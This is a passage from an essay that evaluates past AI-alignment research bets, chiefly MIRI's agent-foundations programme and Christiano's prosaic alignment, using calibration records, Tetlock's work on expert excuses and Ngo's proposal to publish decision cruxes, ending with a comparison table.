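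Soares was unsure whether the programme had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. Whether the bet was right depends on the explanation. The attempt may have been reasonable if nobody could have discovered the difficulty without trying, but if a competent reviewer could have found a flaw in the theory within a week, MIRI should have asked for a review before committing several years to the programme.

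The best evidence for the employee's claim would be a document written before the push began that estimated its chance of success, the resources it would need, and what the same people would otherwise do. Suppose success would have been worth 100 units and had a 2 per cent chance, while an ordinary project had a 50 per cent chance of producing 5 units. The push would have been worth 2 units on average and the ordinary project 2.5, so the push would have been the wrong choice. With a 5 per cent chance, the push would have been worth 5 units on average and would clearly have been the right choice. The phrase "had a shot at being amazing" could describe either case.

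The employee also said that when people at MIRI give a project a certain chance of working out, they seem to be "pretty calibrated". In other words, about a tenth of the projects to which they give a 10 per cent chance succeed. If MIRI has kept dated records of these estimates, publishing them would be strong evidence of good judgement, though it would take many projects. With 20 independent projects that each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability that all of them would fail is

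$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

Even 20 failures in a row would not prove the estimates wrong. After 40, the estimates would be hard to defend, because the chance of that many failures in a row would be only about 1.5 per cent if they were right.

MIRI could also give the original plan to reviewers who do not know how the project ended, which would prevent outcome bias. If the plan is confidential, MIRI could show it to a few trusted reviewers without publishing it. People tend to give long explanations too much credit, so the reviewers should answer specific questions, such as how likely the plan was to work and what it should have achieved by the end of the first year.

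The strongest evidence against the claim would be a warning that MIRI received at the time and ignored, or a missed early goal that led nobody to reconsider the project. MIRI's record on this is fairly good for the 2017 programme. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and a year later it gave up its main effort because the work was too slow for the time it thought was left, though it could have continued for years without outsiders noticing.

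MIRI also said that this failure had not made it less pessimistic about other groups' approaches. That is partly reasonable, but the failure is some evidence about how well MIRI's leaders could judge which approaches were promising, and their pessimism about other approaches depends on the same skill.

Without the original estimates, an outsider can't tell whether the push of 2020 and 2021 was a good decision. The lack of results is only weak evidence against it, and the employee's confidence is only weak evidence in its favour.

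### Excuses that fit every failure

The danger of judging people by what they knew at the time is that almost anyone can say afterwards that a failed bet was right given what they knew. If they could have given the same explanation whatever happened, it is no evidence of good judgement.

Tetlock described this problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts how likely certain political events were if their own view of the world was correct, and how likely they were if a rival view was correct. From these answers, he could calculate how much each result should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied they should.

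The experts Tetlock studied had many ways to explain a failed forecast. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen and they had only been wrong about the date. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said that something unlikely had occurred. Some claimed to have made the right mistake, arguing, for example, that underestimating the Soviet threat would have been worse than overestimating it.

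All of these defences have equivalents in AI safety. For example, Gwern thinks Yudkowsky was wrong mainly about timing, and MIRI has described its research as a long shot. Any of these defences may be true, since unlikely things do happen and some mistakes are worse than others. They are suspect because experts use them mostly when they have been wrong. People who backed deep learning rarely volunteer that it nearly failed, although Hooker's history of graphics chips gives them good grounds to say so.

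Researchers can make the reasoning behind a bet easier to judge by recording their expectations in advance. If a researcher writes in 2017 that a project has a 5 per cent chance of success, and that they will stop if it has no results by 2020, they can later call a failed project a reasonable long shot. They couldn't do so if they had written that it would probably work. Recording the odds also prevents people from taking too much credit for success, because someone who gave a project a 5 per cent chance did not foresee that it would work.

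In *What just happened?*, Ngo similarly proposes that people publish the cruxes of their important decisions, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. They would later either admit that a crux was wrong or say publicly that their cruxes had changed. He prefers statements by individuals because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

Ngo's best example of what happens without such statements is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is a reserve of unused computing power or easy improvements that could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Some safety researchers justified speeding up AI by arguing that using up the reserve early would make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo complains that they applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would hold progress back later.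 However fast AI then improved, a defender of the argument could always imagine that the jump would otherwise have been worse.

A published crux would have made the argument testable. For example, a supporter in 2020 could have written that chips were the main limit on progress, and that the argument would fail if spending on them grew more than tenfold in five years. When companies began to spend far more, everyone could have checked whether the argument still held.

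One weakness of the proposal is that people can choose cruxes that are unlikely to fail or too vague to test. Ngo offers one of his own, that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. It's hard to say what would disprove this, although readers could at least notice if he abandoned it. Publishing cruxes can also conflict with secrecy. Ngo admires MIRI for keeping its research private, since this meant giving up recognition to avoid speeding up AI, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether its failed bets were reasonable. Sealed predictions that an organisation opens after a few years would solve part of this problem.

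Few of the people who shaped the field have publicly looked back at their own decisions. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on human feedback, but finds it more defensive than neutral. He says Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, are among those who have written almost nothing of the kind.

### The tests applied to both programmes

Both sides put a good deal in writing early. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), by the beginning of 2017 one post had explained why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research, and another, by Jessica Taylor, had covered the motivations for highly reliable agent design. MIRI also published research plans and predictions for 2018. After revising its overall picture of the situation, MIRI announced new research directions in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), though it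 also continued its work on agent foundations.

The table's assessment of prosaic alignment is based mainly on Christiano's arguments, because he set his out most fully. Other people joined the programme for different reasons, and some would do worse on these tests. Amodei, for instance, never released his long document on scaling.

| Test | Prosaic alignment | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written down in advance | Yes. Christiano published his main argument in 2016. | Mostly. MIRI published its agenda in 2014, but kept most of its later research private. |
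| Probabilities stated | Partly. ">10%" has no upper limit. | Hardly. The clearest estimates of whether the research would help came from Dewey, an outsider. |
| Recommendation survives other plausible probabilities | Partly. It is fairly secure if prosaic AGI had a 30 per cent chance, but fragile at 10 per cent. | Partly. Neglect justifies a small programme even at low odds, but a large one needs much better odds. |
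| Strongest objection answered | Partly. Christiano answered the claim that prosaic AGI is impossible to align, but not the claim that the work would take too long. | Partly. Soares defended basic theory, but gave no case in which a complete theory of reasoning had fixed a real AI system. |
| Work keeps value if its assumption fails | Partly. Human feedback could help with other systems that learn, but not with hand-written rules. | Yes if the assumption is about which machines people build. No if it is that researchers can find a useful general theory. |
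| Course changed when evidence came | Partly. Christiano reviewed his work on human feedback, but Ngo thinks the promised next step in supervising AI mostly never came. | Yes, though late. MIRI gave up its main 2017 programme after three years and later turned to policy and communications. |
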